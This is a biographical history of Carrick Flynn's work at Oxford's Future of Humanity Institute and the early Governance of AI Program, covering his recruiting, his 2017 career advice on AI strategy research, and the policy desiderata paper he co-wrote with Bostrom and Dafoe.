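# Carrick Flynn and the building of Oxford's Governance of AI Program, with Allan Dafoe and Nick Bostrom

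## From temporary office manager to project manager, 2015 to mid-2017

Carrick Flynn is an American lawyer who came to the University of Oxford in late 2015 to run an office and later became the founding assistant director of its AI governance group. AI governance covers the norms, policies, laws and institutions that shape how people build and use artificial intelligence, and the study of them. The group started in late 2017 as the Governance of AI Program, part of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI). Since 2021 it has been an independent nonprofit, the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). Nick Bostrom and Allan Dafoe directed the Program at Oxford. Bostrom, a philosopher, had founded FHI in 2005 and written *Superintelligence*, a bestseller about the dangers of advanced AI. Dafoe, a political scientist, came from Yale University. Flynn mostly did hiring and organising, with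 some research.

### An institute turns to AI

Bostrom set up FHI to study big questions about humanity's future, which academic funders seldom pay for. The futurist and philanthropist James Martin provided the money, initially for only three years. Anders Sandberg (2024), who worked there for nearly two decades, recalled in his final report on the institute, *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, that money was short in the early years. FHI had three salaried researchers besides the director, and they did a fair amount of work to satisfy grants rather than because they thought it mattered most. Much of that work concerned the ethics of human enhancement, especially ways of improving how people think.

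By about 2010 that work was winding down. People at FHI had worried about AI for years, but it had been a small part of their research until Bostrom began a book in 2009 about existential risks, threats that could wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. He had been publishing on the subject since at least 2002. The chapter on AI kept growing until it became a separate book. FHI circulated an early manuscript at its first AI conference, in January 2011, and hired two researchers on technical AI safety, Stuart Armstrong and Daniel Dewey, in 2011 and 2012. The book was published in 2014 as *Superintelligence*.

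AI safety in this technical sense is about getting a system to do what its makers intend, or at least letting them stop it when it doesn't. In 2016, for example, Armstrong wrote a paper with Laurent Orseau of the AI company DeepMind on how people can repeatedly interrupt software that learns by trial and error without the interruptions changing what it learns.

Sandberg described his colleagues as reasoning that even a full technical solution to that problem might not be enough, because getting people to develop and deploy AI safely was a separate set of problems. For example, a company racing a rival might skip the solution to save a few months, or a government might want a perfectly obedient system for bad ends.

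FHI called the study of those problems "AI strategy", by which it meant how humanity can best handle the arrival of advanced AI. In 2016 there were still only a few papers and drafts on the subject. Bostrom had written about openness in AI development, which builds trust and speeds up some research but also creates risks. The philosopher Toby Ord had drafted a study of what the making of the atomic bomb might teach people about AI. Ord also had an early paper on arms races, which suggested that the players might have strong incentives to avoid a race to the precipice if all of them were rational. It is far from certain that they would be, and people who study how states behave could help philosophers with that question.

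### The Strategic Artificial Intelligence Research Centre

The Program grew out of the Strategic Artificial Intelligence Research Centre, a joint venture of Oxford and Cambridge that Bostrom directed. Kumar (2016) reproduced the summary of the centre's original proposal in *AI Researcher Nick Bostrom*, a page for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that funds work on AI risk. The applicants wrote that policy had often lagged behind earlier powerful technologies, such as nuclear fission, and that catastrophic risks had followed. Safety strategies for superhuman AI might take decades to put in place, so they argued that work had to start before such AI existed. They worried about "bad actors", including irresponsible governments, and about what the technology itself might be capable of. The centre would develop policies for governments and companies and test them in advance.

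The Future of Life Institute gave $1.5 million, using money from Elon Musk and the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making organisation. The University of Oxford, in *Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research on safe and beneficial artificial intelligence* (2015), put the sum at £1m and called it the largest award in a programme that had drawn nearly 300 applicants. The university credited FHI's growth to the success of Bostrom's book and said the grant would make FHI the world's largest research institute working on technical and policy responses to smarter-than-human AI. FHI was still small at the end of 2016, with about 24 people, including research associates and support staff, after growing by a third in a year.

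Creighton (2018), in *Governing AI*, dated the centre's founding to 2015, while Sandberg dated it to 2016. Both dates have some support. Oxford announced the grant on 1 July 2015, but it was in its summer 2016 update that the Future of Humanity Institute (2016) reported hiring Jan Leike, a machine learning researcher, and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher, for the centre. FHI also held two workshops on the centre's subjects in May 2016. One, with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, covered topics from technical control of AI to geopolitics. The other, with Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, covered the classification of risks, international governance and surveillance.

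### Flynn's arrival

Flynn's background was in law and international work and had little to do with computers. He graduated from the University of Oregon in economics and international studies in 2008, and from Yale Law School in 2011. At Yale he worked on a human rights journal, an international law journal and a project that helped Iraqi refugees. *Carrick Flynn*, a biography from CSET, the Washington research centre where he later worked, also lists work with public interest organisations in Kenya, Liberia, Timor-Leste, India, Malaysia and Ethiopia.

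Flynn described his arrival in an endnote to a September 2017 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a website for people trying to work out how to do the most good. He wrote that about two years earlier he "snuck into FHI" on a three-week contract as a temporary office manager, flying over from the United States at four days' notice for the chance to become fluent in the field. He compared this to working his way up from the mail room, but warned that his case was probably not typical, because he already had a strong CV, and that it was not necessarily one to encourage. He still thought that anyone working in FHI's offices could learn a huge amount by osmosis.

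Bostrom remembered it a little differently. In a tribute to FHI's administrators, which Sandberg printed in the final report, he recalled Flynn coming over with a Yale law degree "to volunteer to help out with initially the lowest-level office tasks". In the other account, Flynn was an office manager on a temporary contract.

Flynn's version is safer to rely on. He was writing about his own job some two years after he took it, and his account agrees with a CV from January 2016, on which Flynn (2016) called himself acting office manager from November 2015. Bostrom's recollection appeared in print more than eight years after the event, and he was making a point about how overqualified his administrators were. He may have used "volunteer" loosely, for someone who offers to do a job that Yale law graduates don't normally want. And at an institute of fewer than twenty people, an office manager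 could easily have spent his days on lowly tasks. The CV also shows that Flynn still held the post in January, so the three weeks had run into a third calendar month.

### Project manager and recruiter

During 2016 the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) moved Flynn to the research side. In its annual review for that year, FHI reported hiring him as research project manager and placed him with the new researchers rather than under operations, which covered hiring, finance, contracts and offices. The month is uncertain. In its summer update, FHI named Leike and Brundage as new research staff but not Flynn, which suggests he moved in the second half of the year. This evidence is weak because a short newsletter can easily omit a change of post.

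In 2016 Flynn and Dafoe set up the Global Politics of AI Research Group, which Dafoe led. That December, FHI released a working paper by Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn, in that order, on what good policy towards superintelligent AI should achieve. The list of the centre's ongoing projects on Kumar's page names only Bostrom and Dafoe for that paper. Flynn may have joined them later, or the list may be incomplete.

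He took on recruitment at about the same time. In September 2017 he wrote that he had been FHI's main recruiter for over a year, so he must have started by about September 2016. By then he was also project manager for the AI strategy programme, though he added that he was writing in neither capacity. No separate announcement marks the step from research project manager to AI strategy project manager, which may have been a change of emphasis more than a new job.

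It was a good time to be recruiting. FHI planned to focus more on AI strategy in 2017, and at the end of 2016 it was trying to recruit a leading international relations specialist with an interest in AI from a top American university. FHI didn't name the person, but the description fits Dafoe, who arrived on leave from Yale in 2017. In its update for the first quarter of 2017, the Future of Humanity Institute (2017) reported a new grant of roughly £1.7m from Open Philanthropy, more than the £1.3m or so it expected to spend that year. By the summer it had secured 50% more office space, though it intended to share this with a proposed institute for effective altruism.

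### Crime detection that reveals only the crime

Flynn also did some research of his own. The Future of Humanity Institute's *Q2 2017 FHI Quarterly Update* (2017), which covers April to June, reports that he had begun working on "structuredly transparent crime detection using AI and encryption" and had been to an effective altruism conference in Boston.

The awkward adverb comes from "structured transparency", the idea of arranging a flow of information so that the people watching learn the one thing they have a reason to know and nothing else. An ordinary bag scanner at a courthouse door shows the guard everything in a bag, including medicine and birthday presents as well as any knife. A computer placed between the bag and the guard could examine the same image, light a red lamp if it found a knife, and then delete the image. The guard would learn whether there was a knife without seeing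 the owner's medicine. A dog trained to sniff out explosives does roughly the same job, since it can't tell its handler what else is in the suitcase.

AI and encryption would do different jobs in such a system. AI software that can recognise a knife in an X-ray, or signs of fraud in a mass of bank records, would inspect the data in place of a person. Encryption would prevent whoever runs the computer from seeing the images. Some cryptographic methods let a computer calculate with data while the data stay scrambled, so the operator never sees the contents of the bag and the guard can unscramble only the final yes or no. These methods are much slower than ordinary computing, which matters a good deal when scanning a whole city's records. FHI gave no design for Flynn's project, so it is unclear how he meant to combine the two.

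Even a perfect scanner would leave a large problem, because somebody has to choose what it detects. A government could have it search for banned pamphlets instead of knives, and it would find them just as discreetly. And if the software wrongly flags one bag in a hundred, guards at a busy station will be opening innocent people's luggage all day, and most of the privacy will be lost.

The project relates to AI strategy because some people in the field were willing to consider extensive surveillance. If small groups could one day use a powerful technology to do enormous harm, a society might want to watch for it closely, and the ordinary ways of doing so are ugly. In his 2017 post, Flynn said he had heard thoughtful people tentatively argue that invasive surveillance might be a good thing, which he found very counter-intuitive. Detection that revealed only the crime would make the choice between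 safety and privacy less stark, though Flynn did not link the argument to his own project in that post.

People at FHI were already working on the topic when he took it up. By the end of 2016 some of its researchers and half a dozen volunteers had started a project on technologies for surveillance and structured transparency, and in early 2017 FHI credited Eric Drexler, best known for his work on nanotechnology, with helping to start one on structured transparency. It did not mention Flynn in connection with either project. In 2020 Andrew Trask and several co-authors, including Dafoe and FHI's Ben Garfinkel, published *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency*, a paper on the idea. The paper covers the same subject as Flynn's project, and some of its co-authors were his colleagues, but that is not evidence that it came out of his project.

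By the autumn, FHI no longer mentioned crime detection when describing Flynn's work. For July to September 2017, it reported first that he was helping to build and organise the AI strategy team, and then that he was researching surveillance in general, international coordination of research, how to build up a new field, and whether power in a world with advanced AI would end up in one place or several (Future of Humanity Institute, 2017).

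## Hiring for a field without settled questions, 2017

On 27 September 2017, Flynn published a long piece of career advice on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Personal thoughts on careers in AI policy and strategy*. He wrote that the views were his own and that he wouldn't be surprised if they changed. Twelve people commented on drafts, including Dafoe, Brundage and the researchers Ben Garfinkel and Jade Leung. Flynn put several of their disagreements into the endnotes.

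As a recruiter, Flynn had the awkward message that the field badly needed people but that FHI and the few places like it had no immediate use for most of the talented people who wanted to help.

### Disentanglement research

Flynn separated research on AI strategy from what he called policy implementation, meaning the lobbying, party politics, communications and funding that put a policy into effect. Implementation mostly has to wait for research, since nobody can usefully lobby for a policy until someone has worked out which one to pursue. He thought the research was stuck because its central questions were enormous, vague and tangled up with one another. For example, how openly AI researchers should publish depends partly on whether openness would speed up a race between countries. The race depends on how much each country expects to gain by coming first, and that depends on whether advanced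 AI would leave power in one place or several, which openness also affects.

He called the work of pulling such questions apart "disentanglement research", a "squishy made-up term" that he meant to use only in this post. It is a way of working that people could use in other fields too, and it suits young fields whose basic concepts and methods are not yet settled. When it goes well, it produces smaller questions that an economist or a historian can answer with their usual methods.

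In an example for the endnotes, Garfinkel asked which "AI development scenarios" were plausible and how their policy implications differed. At one extreme, AI might improve steadily, piece by piece, as industrial technology did. At the other, a sudden breakthrough or an "intelligence explosion" might take the world straight from the AI of 2017 to systems better than people at nearly everything. Garfinkel thought the real course would probably not look much like either extreme. The economist Robin Hanson, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky and FHI's Eric Drexler had each emphasised a different scenario, but they had trouble explaining to each other exactly what they meant, and terms such as "recursive self-improvement" were too vague to help much.

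The differences matter once someone proposes a law. One of Flynn's open questions was whether AI accidents should carry strict liability, under which a company pays for the harm its product causes even if it took reasonable care. If AI improves gradually, this could work quite well. Early accidents would be small, courts would award damages, and companies would learn to be careful before their systems became really dangerous. After a sudden jump, the first serious accident might do far more harm than any company could pay for, so the threat of a lawsuit would be a much weaker deterrent.

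So a legislator needs to know which features of a scenario determine whether strict liability is a good policy. Speed is evidently one, and another might be whether small failures come before large ones. A fast transition with plenty of small failures might favour liability after all. Disentangling means sorting scenarios by the features that change which policy is best. Garfinkel wanted a classification that could show that a policy would help in two scenarios but not in a third, or that people should try to steer towards one scenario and away from another. He wrote that AI strategy was "not there yet". He also wondered whether anyone could cleanly separate nearer problems, such as autonomous weapons, from long-term ones, and whether the answer would vary by scenario.

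### A rare and unpredictable skill

Flynn believed that very few people could do disentanglement. He had tried and failed, and he had watched people he considered much smarter than himself struggle too. He thought it was a separate aptitude that need not go with other talents, and he named Bostrom as a fantastic example of someone who had it. He could easily recognise good disentanglement once someone had finished it, much as he could appreciate a great novel without being able to write one, but the only good predictor he knew of was past success.

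In a field with only a few papers, almost nobody has a record, and a recruiter who insists on one will keep finding the same handful of people. To get around this, Flynn told readers who were unsure of themselves to pick a question, try to answer it and send in the result if it went well. He admitted he was little help on how to do this. His best advice was to read around, find a topic and "do magic". Leung was more practical. She suggested modelling one area of the field, showing its parts and how they affect each other, or breaking down one possible future into hypotheses that don't overlap and together cover every case.

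He based all this on his own experience, and some reviewers doubted that disentanglement was so central. They accepted it as a real kind of research, as far as he could tell, but disagreed with him about how many well-defined questions were already available and how much people would learn by simply answering them.

If Flynn was right, most other researchers and nearly all lobbyists would have to wait until a few people had made the questions manageable. He advised them to use the time to go to graduate school, build up their CVs, stay close to the effective altruism community and look for influential jobs, especially in the US federal government, even where the odds of getting one were low. He wanted people to be in position already when the direction became clear, because there might be very little time to act on it.

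### Whom FHI wanted

The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) had plenty of volunteers but too few people to run things. In its review of 2016, it counted eleven research members and more than thirty volunteers in the Global Politics of AI Research Group alone. Flynn wrote that FHI needed to fill four operations posts, senior and junior, within the next few months, and that it wanted a temporary junior person immediately, preferably an EU citizen. Other organisations in the field had similar gaps. He ranked the shortage of operations staff as a smaller problem than the research bottleneck, but thought it made the bottleneck worse, because a group without enough managers and administrators can't absorb new researchers.

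One reader asked what an operations job involved and why nobody was filling the posts. After FHI closed in 2024, Flynn gave an example of the work on the Forum, under the username carrickflynn. He wrote that he had once needed 308 emails to get a small grant into FHI's account, after both the funder and the university had approved it.

Flynn recommended junior operations work to people fresh out of college who wanted a few years to find their feet. One reviewer worried that highly qualified people who took junior jobs expecting to move straight into research could cause awkward relations and an unhealthy culture. Flynn, who had come in as a temporary office manager, thought the warning was probably right, or at least plausible. He told readers to treat such a job as useful work and good training, but not as an immediate way into strategy research.

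On the research side, FHI was advertising two posts in AI macrostrategy, the study of what matters most for humanity's long-run future as it bears on AI. Applications closed on 29 September, two days after Flynn's post went up. He also asked to hear from people with particular expertise:

- Mandarin, Chinese politics or China's machine learning community
- international relations, including international law, the design of institutions and the history of transformative technologies
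- high-level experience in policy, diplomacy or defence
- forecasting, of technology or anything else
- economics, survey analysis and other quantitative social science
- law and policy

People who couldn't or wouldn't come to Oxford could sometimes work remotely, and Flynn offered to refer candidates to other organisations. But he thought strategy researchers would ideally gather in one or more groups. The Future of Humanity Institute's AI strategy programme was trying to become the first such group, and Flynn said it was recruiting "aggressively". Borderline candidates could apply for an internship, or send in a CV anyway in case they had underrated themselves. That winter the institute was still looking for an intern in AI policy and governance.

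FHI had relied on track records before. Its August 2016 notice *The Future of Humanity Institute is hiring* advertised a two-year post as research project manager, the title Flynn held by the end of that year. FHI wanted someone who had already managed a research project independently and contributed to large policy reports. Experience with effective altruism was an advantage but not essential.

Dafoe put less weight on rare talent. The careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours interviewed him, apparently in 2017, and published the interview as *Allan Dafoe on trying to prepare the world...* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018). Asked what he would look for in a doctoral student, he named intelligence and drive, and said he didn't know of anything that set this field apart from others. He thought even people from outside the most useful backgrounds could probably retrain within a year. He advised newcomers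 to read, look for a part of the problem that suited them and email someone, perhaps Flynn.

Dafoe credited Flynn with the idea of "disentangling research" and agreed that it seemed to be the highest priority. He added that it was hard to do at scale, and that there was already plenty of "normal science" to do, meaning research on questions clear enough to start on. A historian could study the Baruch Plan, the failed American proposal of 1946 to put atomic energy under international control. Economists could model a race to develop a technology, and other social scientists could study public opinion. He blamed slow progress more on a lack of time than on the difficulty of the problems. He and his colleagues had ideas they hadn't written up because they were so busy building a community and speaking at events.

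This diagnosis is milder than Flynn's and probably better, since Dafoe could name the projects. If he was right, many of the people Flynn advised to prepare and wait could have started on something immediately, provided somebody had time to supervise them.

### What to tell governments

Flynn thought anyone could safely make only three or perhaps four recommendations to governments. They should fund safety research, commit to the principle that advanced AI is for the common good, and avoid arms races. His fourth suggestion, which he called tentative, was to pay for joint research projects between governments. These would be in fairly neutral countries, open to any member and strongly committed to the common good.

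Brundage doubted that any detailed proposal would hold up, given how much was still unknown. A big new international project might leak information that would otherwise have stayed private, and arguments over its details might make AI more political than was wise. Governments could instead offer money or computer hardware to existing developers who let inspectors in. He expected that to have drawbacks too, and argued that nobody yet knew which approach was better. Another reader, Lee Sharkey, was more taken with joint projects but could find very little written about them, and suggested treating them as a research priority instead of a recommendation.

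The three firm recommendations avoid this trouble mainly by being general. A minister who agrees to avoid an arms race still doesn't know whether to set up a national AI laboratory, which Flynn listed among the unanswered questions. He didn't trust ordinary political instincts to settle these questions. He had heard thoughtful people argue, tentatively, that openness and antitrust law might be bad in this area, and that weaker cyber security might be good.

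His main reason for holding back was that early choices are hard to undo. It is difficult to pass a law that is the exact opposite of one you recently lobbied for, and an arms race is much easier to start than to stop. Brundage similarly warned, in the *Guide to working in AI policy and strategy* that he wrote for 80,000 Hours and to which Flynn sent his readers, that promoting AI as a strategic advantage without saying enough about cooperation could make a race more likely. He also favoured research over advocacy for the time being, because there were few good proposals to advocate. But the two men were colleagues who commented on each other's drafts, so their agreement doesn't count for much as independent support.

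### Objections from readers

One reader pointed out that AI strategy depends on governments, companies and academic communities, and that people may understand such complicated institutions better from experience than from theory. The reader, who had experience of the medical establishment, expected that if ten smart effective altruists produced a tidy set of hypotheses about it, the result would be nonsense that an experienced insider could dismiss in minutes.

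Flynn did want people with high-level policy experience, and he told most of his readers to go and work in institutions. But in his plan, those who went into government would mostly wait there until researchers had worked out a direction, while the reader expected them to help find it. Brundage warns in his guide that much of what matters in policy-making, such as who the key people are and what is politically possible, isn't in books or articles, which supports the reader's view. It is hard to see how anyone could disentangle much of a question like liability or inspections without that knowledge.

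Another reader, who claimed an inside view of policy-making, objected to waiting at all. China had published a national AI strategy a few months earlier, Washington think tanks were hiring AI staff, and policymakers had noticed Vladimir Putin's remark that month about the strategic importance of AI. The reader argued that governments were going to make AI policy anyway, and that if careful people stayed out, less careful people would write it and gain the influence that comes with being early. Those who spoke first might also get officials to think of AI as a safety problem before they thought of it as a military advantage. Reversible mistakes would also do less harm if made early, when people could still learn from them.

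Flynn's own premise supports this objection. If early laws are hard to reverse, so are the early laws other people make, and staying silent doesn't keep anyone's options open. The reader wanted less confidence in the consensus against immediate action, not immediate action itself. Another commenter thought that the chance to act in some areas might last only one to five years, and asked whether disentanglement would ever make policy goals clear enough. Trying things and correcting them might work better than waiting.

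Several readers couldn't tell what disentanglement research was. One had searched FHI's website and another institute's for the word and found nothing, because Flynn had only just made it up. This reader wanted three examples, each with a short summary, and a list of open questions. Sharkey asked for examples from outside AI strategy. Another reader proposed a graded test, with an essay of a page or two on a badly defined question, and complained that Flynn had announced a problem and then discouraged everyone from helping with it. The test was a sensible idea, because Flynn had written that finished work was easy to judge, and a short essay would have given FHI something to judge from people with no track record.

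When a reader asked which existing disciplines came closest, Flynn replied, "Really well done analytic philosophy", and again recommended Bostrom's work. He also saw similarities to what mathematicians, theoretical physicists and model builders often do. His other examples were Thomas Schelling on nuclear security, Ronald Coase in economics and the physicist Richard Feynman, though he put a question mark after Feynman's name.

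Schelling and Coase make the idea much clearer. Schelling treated nuclear deterrence as a kind of bargaining, in which each side's best move depends on what it expects the other to do, and this gave other people definite problems to work on. Coase asked why companies exist if markets are so efficient. His answer, that using a market has its own costs, gave later economists something to study. But both are famous for rare successes, so their examples were of limited use to a newcomer wondering what a decent first attempt would look like.

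The term Flynn invented for the post is still in use. The EA Forum's *Disentanglement research* page now collects about two dozen posts, on subjects including nuclear security and protection against biological threats.

### Eleven months later

In August 2018 Creighton reported that Leung, by then a researcher with the Program, still saw no "sufficiently robust and concrete policy recommendations for the near term". Leung said some concrete research was under way, but much of the work was still framing the issues and finding out where research was needed. She also wanted more researchers. Her assessment sounds bleaker than Flynn's list of three or four recommendations because she was asking for proposals that were concrete as well as robust, and Flynn's three firm ones were not very concrete.

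Her statement fits Flynn's view that the questions were hard and would delay everything else. It fits the objection to waiting just as well, since nearly a year had passed and the team still had nothing specific to offer a government. Dafoe gave an explanation somewhere between the two in his interview, saying that the group had already glimpsed some policy recommendations but needed to do much more work before it was ready to share them.

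Flynn's post is now labeled "No longer endorsed". Three years after it appeared, a reader asked him to reassess the bottleneck and say whether there were more openings in the field. He didn't reply there, and he doesn't explain in any of his Forum comments why he withdrew his endorsement.

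## The Program's launch, team and first agenda, 2017 to 2018

Flynn published his career advice in September 2017, and the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) launched the Governance of AI Program before the end of the year. In its review of the year's last quarter, FHI named Bostrom and Dafoe as co-directors and said they would use research and policy work to steer the development of AI "toward the common good". The Program would follow current uses of AI in politics, justice, the economy and cybersecurity, but it would mainly study more advanced systems that nobody had built yet.

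Dafoe was already leading the Global Politics of AI Research Group, which began during his time at Yale. His slides for a talk in December 2017 still listed both Yale and FHI as his affiliations. *AI*, a University of Oxford case study for Britain's 2021 assessment of university research, dates his employment at Oxford from September 2018.

The directors were talking to politicians from the start. Bostrom testified to a House of Lords committee on AI in October 2017, and a parliamentary group quoted Dafoe in its report on a meeting that month. The University of Oxford counted both as influence on policy, in a document whose purpose was to claim such influence. The Lords committee went on to recommend more money for doctoral places in AI, and wanted applicants for research funding to show awareness of how others might misuse the results, but it had also heard from many other people.

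Most of FHI's new money came from Open Philanthropy. Sandberg lists two major grants, £1.6m in 2017 (presumably the one FHI had put at roughly £1.7m) and £13.3m in 2018. The second was the largest donation Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy had ever received. FHI never spent a large part of it because the faculty limited and later froze hiring. Both grants went to FHI as a whole, and Sandberg doesn't give the Program's share.

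### The early team

A group photograph in Sandberg's final report shows Bostrom, Dafoe, Flynn, Ben Garfinkel, Jade Leung, Baobao Zhang, Tanya Singh, Roxanne Heston and Laura Pomarius. Garfinkel and Leung were researchers. Zhang had worked with Dafoe on a survey that asked AI researchers when machines would outperform people. The resulting paper came sixteenth in a ranking of 2017's most discussed academic papers in any field. Singh was an administrator, and Bostrom remembered her working 21 or 22 hours a day for weeks. Sandberg doesn't give Heston's or Pomarius's job.

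Flynn's title of founding assistant director comes from two short biographies, one by CSET and one on the website of Brookings, a think tank that published an article of his. Neither gives his dates or duties. Both use the name Centre for the Governance of AI, which the group took after its launch, so Flynn may have become assistant director at the start or some months later. FHI didn't mention him when it announced the Program.

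Flynn may well have continued hiring people and managing projects, but neither biography confirms it. Brundage, who worked at FHI until August 2018 while finishing a doctorate elsewhere, thanked Flynn, Dafoe, Bostrom and Andrew Snyder-Beattie in his dissertation for being understanding when he had to juggle several research projects. This is slight evidence that Flynn was still managing, since people usually thank a manager for that, but Brundage called all four his colleagues.

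### Advice for people who disagree

*Policy Desiderata in the Development of Machine Superintelligence*, a 2016 working paper by Flynn and both directors, was about policy for machines far more intelligent than people. They later revised it heavily and changed the title, and Oxford University Press published it in a 2020 collection on the ethics of AI. By 2018 all three gave the Program as their affiliation. They didn't record who wrote which parts.

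In the later version, *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (2018), Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn assume that superintelligence might arrive this century and ask what would follow. People want different things from policy, so the three look for changes of direction that people could accept whatever their existing views, rather than arguing for one moral theory, or picking one and working out its consequences, as a philosopher normally would.

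Take economic equality. Let X be the weight that someone thinks governments should give it today, and let Y stand for the special circumstances that superintelligence would bring. The authors want a function, f_Y(X), that gives the weight the same person should put on equality in those circumstances. In the simplest case it adds a fixed amount to everyone's starting point:

f_Y(X) = X + c

Suppose a socialist gives equality 8 out of 10 and a libertarian gives it 2. If c is 1, they should move to 9 and 3. They still disagree as much as before, but they can agree on which way policy ought to move. Mathematicians call this a vector field, in which every point in a space, here a political position, has an arrow attached to it.

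The method depends on the arrows forming a pattern. If superintelligence had a different implication for every ideology, the function would be only a "lookup table", and the authors could give no general advice. They also leave out patterns that nobody would want as policy. For example, if two rivals both had more reason than usual to attack each other, both arrows would point towards aggression, but neither rival would want everyone to follow them.

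The results are a list of policy desiderata, properties that a good policy towards superintelligent AI should have. There are twelve, in four groups:

- Efficiency: the world develops superintelligence reasonably soon, makes it safe, avoids needless chaos, and can take drastic action if it would otherwise fail to coordinate and destroy itself.
- Allocation: everyone who bears the risk gets a share of the benefits, cheap good causes receive money, and wealth and power don't shift more than they have to.
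- Population: nobody mistreats digital minds that can suffer, and societies coordinate the creation of new ones. Otherwise a digital citizen could win an election by copying itself a million times.
- Process: whoever is in charge is wise and understands the technology, can act quickly, and can change old rules that no longer fit.

### A little generosity in a very rich world

The allocation group includes a desideratum called "epsilon-magnanimity". Epsilon is the usual mathematical symbol for a tiny positive quantity, and the idea is that a tiny amount of generosity could do a lot of good if the world became rich enough.

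Bostrom and colleagues consider what it would take to give each of the 7.6 billion people alive in 2018 an income of $40,000 a year. This would cost about $304 trillion a year, which is impossible today because the whole world produced only $81 trillion in 2017, or $128 trillion after adjusting for price differences between countries. For that to be just 5% of output, the world economy would have to reach about $6 quadrillion, which is 50 to 75 times its 2017 size.

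That increase would take only about six doublings. Output per person doubled roughly every 35 years over the past century, so six doublings at that pace would take about two centuries. The economist Robin Hanson, whose estimate the paper uses, expects that the economy could double every year or even every month after human-level machine intelligence arrives. At those rates, six doublings would take between six months and six years.

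A basic income would then be much easier to defend. In the imagined economy it would be generous and cost a twentieth of output, and machines could do almost all the work. Today it would be small, take a larger share of output, and might persuade many people to stop working.

The same growth changes which kind of selfishness people should worry about. If a state were so rich that 0.1% of its output could give everyone on Earth an excellent life, it might not matter much whether it gave 0.1% or 10%, but it would matter enormously if it gave nothing. So the authors think preventing generosity from falling to zero matters more than raising its average level.

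They restrict this to causes that a limited sum can satisfy and that people oppose mainly because of the cost. Preserving old buildings would probably qualify, but a religious law that half the population hated would not, even if it cost little to enforce.

### Objections to the paper

Epsilon-magnanimity suits the method well, since a socialist and a libertarian could both accept it without giving up much. Continuity, also in the allocation group, suits it less well. Bostrom and colleagues argue that superintelligence makes extreme shifts of wealth and power more likely, so anyone who dislikes such shifts should put more weight on preventing them. But a person with nothing might welcome such a shift. In a footnote, the authors concede that if everyone swapped places at random, people who started out poor could expect to gain at the expense of the elite.

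They reply that people who favour redistribution for unselfish reasons generally want less inequality, and wouldn't be satisfied if a few of the poor traded places with the rich. This is true, but it doesn't answer a poor person who is just looking out for himself. They say they want to be fairly neutral between private interests as well as moral views, but they mean the interests of "influential actors", which suggests that this neutrality doesn't extend to him.

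A reader who summarized the paper in a forum post, *(notes on) Policy Desiderata for Superintelligent AI*, liked it and found its recommendations reasonable and simple, but wasn't sure what it was for. The paper didn't explain how much of the full list its authors thought they had found, or why it was worth making one so early. The reader guessed that Bostrom was starting a policy group under Dafoe and had written down the obvious policy implications of *Superintelligence* as a starting point. That seems to me a plausible description of the result, whatever the motive was.

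A commenter on the same page raised a deeper problem. Someone who judges policy by how much people can consume may care about different facts from someone who judges it by dignity and relationships. News that matters a great deal to one may barely affect the other, so their arrows may not point the same way. The authors admit that the method fails without a pattern, and it is unclear how many of the twelve desiderata have one. Safety surely does, because almost nobody wants AI to destroy humanity.

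The ability to take drastic action is much more contentious. The authors' examples include intensive global surveillance and a world order with a single decision-maker. They recommend such measures only if the alternative is catastrophe. But someone would probably have to build the surveillance system before knowing whether the world needed it, and a tyrant could then use it. The forum reader thought global surveillance seemed "terrible on the face of it" and suspected there were subtler options.

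The political theorists Erman and Furendal (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Political Legitimacy of Global Governance*, argue that people often treat AI governance as a matter of getting good outcomes and avoiding bad ones, and so risk overlooking procedure, above all whether those who govern have a legitimate right to. They are criticising the wider debate, but some of this applies to the paper, because its process group is mostly about wisdom, speed and flexibility, which are useful for getting good results. It also discusses consent and political participation, but as principles that people may have to re-examine. For example, consent would mean much less if a machine could talk almost anyone into almost anything.

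### Dafoe's research agenda

The paper describes what good policy would look like but doesn't propose any. Dafoe's *AI Governance* (2018) lists the research needed first. He finished a first draft in July 2017 and published the full version in August 2018.

Flynn quoted an early draft in an endnote to his career advice. Dafoe had divided AI strategy into four clusters of research, which he explained by comparing the field to building a new city. Work on the technical landscape is like studying the price and strength of steel. Politics covers the developers, residents and businesses who want different things, and how they might cooperate instead of harming one another. Governance is about which roads, laws and customs would make the best city, and includes drawing up master plans. Policy means writing the actual rules for building it.

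In the published agenda Dafoe kept the city but dropped the policy cluster. He renamed the third cluster "ideal governance" and used "AI governance" for the whole field. He had already cut the clusters to three by December 2017, when he presented the scheme in *Governing the AI Revolution* to a workshop on machine learning and security. The change suited a group that had few policies to recommend, though he may just have wanted a tidier scheme.

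Leung had noticed a related gap in Flynn's terms, which left out the work of comparing policies that could put a strategy into effect. This work is needed after strategy research and before any lobbying or negotiating. Some of it fits under ideal governance, which has a part on institutions and mechanisms.

Dafoe concentrated on extreme risks. He was careful to add that this didn't mean they were likely, or even that they were the most important ones. He thought they often needed earlier attention than opportunities did and that markets were less likely to deal with them, and he was writing for people who already cared about extreme stakes, many of them effective altruists. He named four dangers:

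- governments use surveillance, lie detection and autonomous weapons to make totalitarian rule very hard to overthrow
- AI upsets the balance between great powers and leads to war, perhaps nuclear war
- someone builds superhuman AI that doesn't share human values
- competition forces everyone to keep giving up what they care about in order to keep up

The first of these is in tension with the desiderata paper, because a world that can impose intensive surveillance in an emergency is also closer to making tyranny permanent.

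To explain why the work was urgent, Dafoe asked readers to imagine that, within a year, a leading laboratory came to believe a big push would give it superhuman abilities in areas such as hacking, persuasion or military strategy within six to 24 months. The laboratory wouldn't know which abilities would come first or how to make them safe, and governments might start to race. He described AI governance as the problem of preparing for this situation and any other as serious.

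Time matters because safety work might be slow. Dafoe's December slides gave a range of views on how much safety work would add to the cost of building advanced AI, from 10% to 1,000%. On one view, the safety problem wouldn't be hard if developers had two years to work on a finished system, but would be nearly impossible if they didn't. If so, an agreement that gives developers those two years could matter as much as a technical discovery.

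The agenda is long, and Dafoe compared it to a firehose. He advised researchers to choose questions that were important, neglected, possible to answer and suited to their skills, but his simplest rule was to pick whatever grabbed them and "start furiously working". This was much more encouraging than Flynn's advice to most readers, which was to prepare and wait.

Dafoe wrote most of the text. He thanked about forty people for comments, conversations and related work, and Flynn and Bostrom were among the thirteen he thanked "especially".

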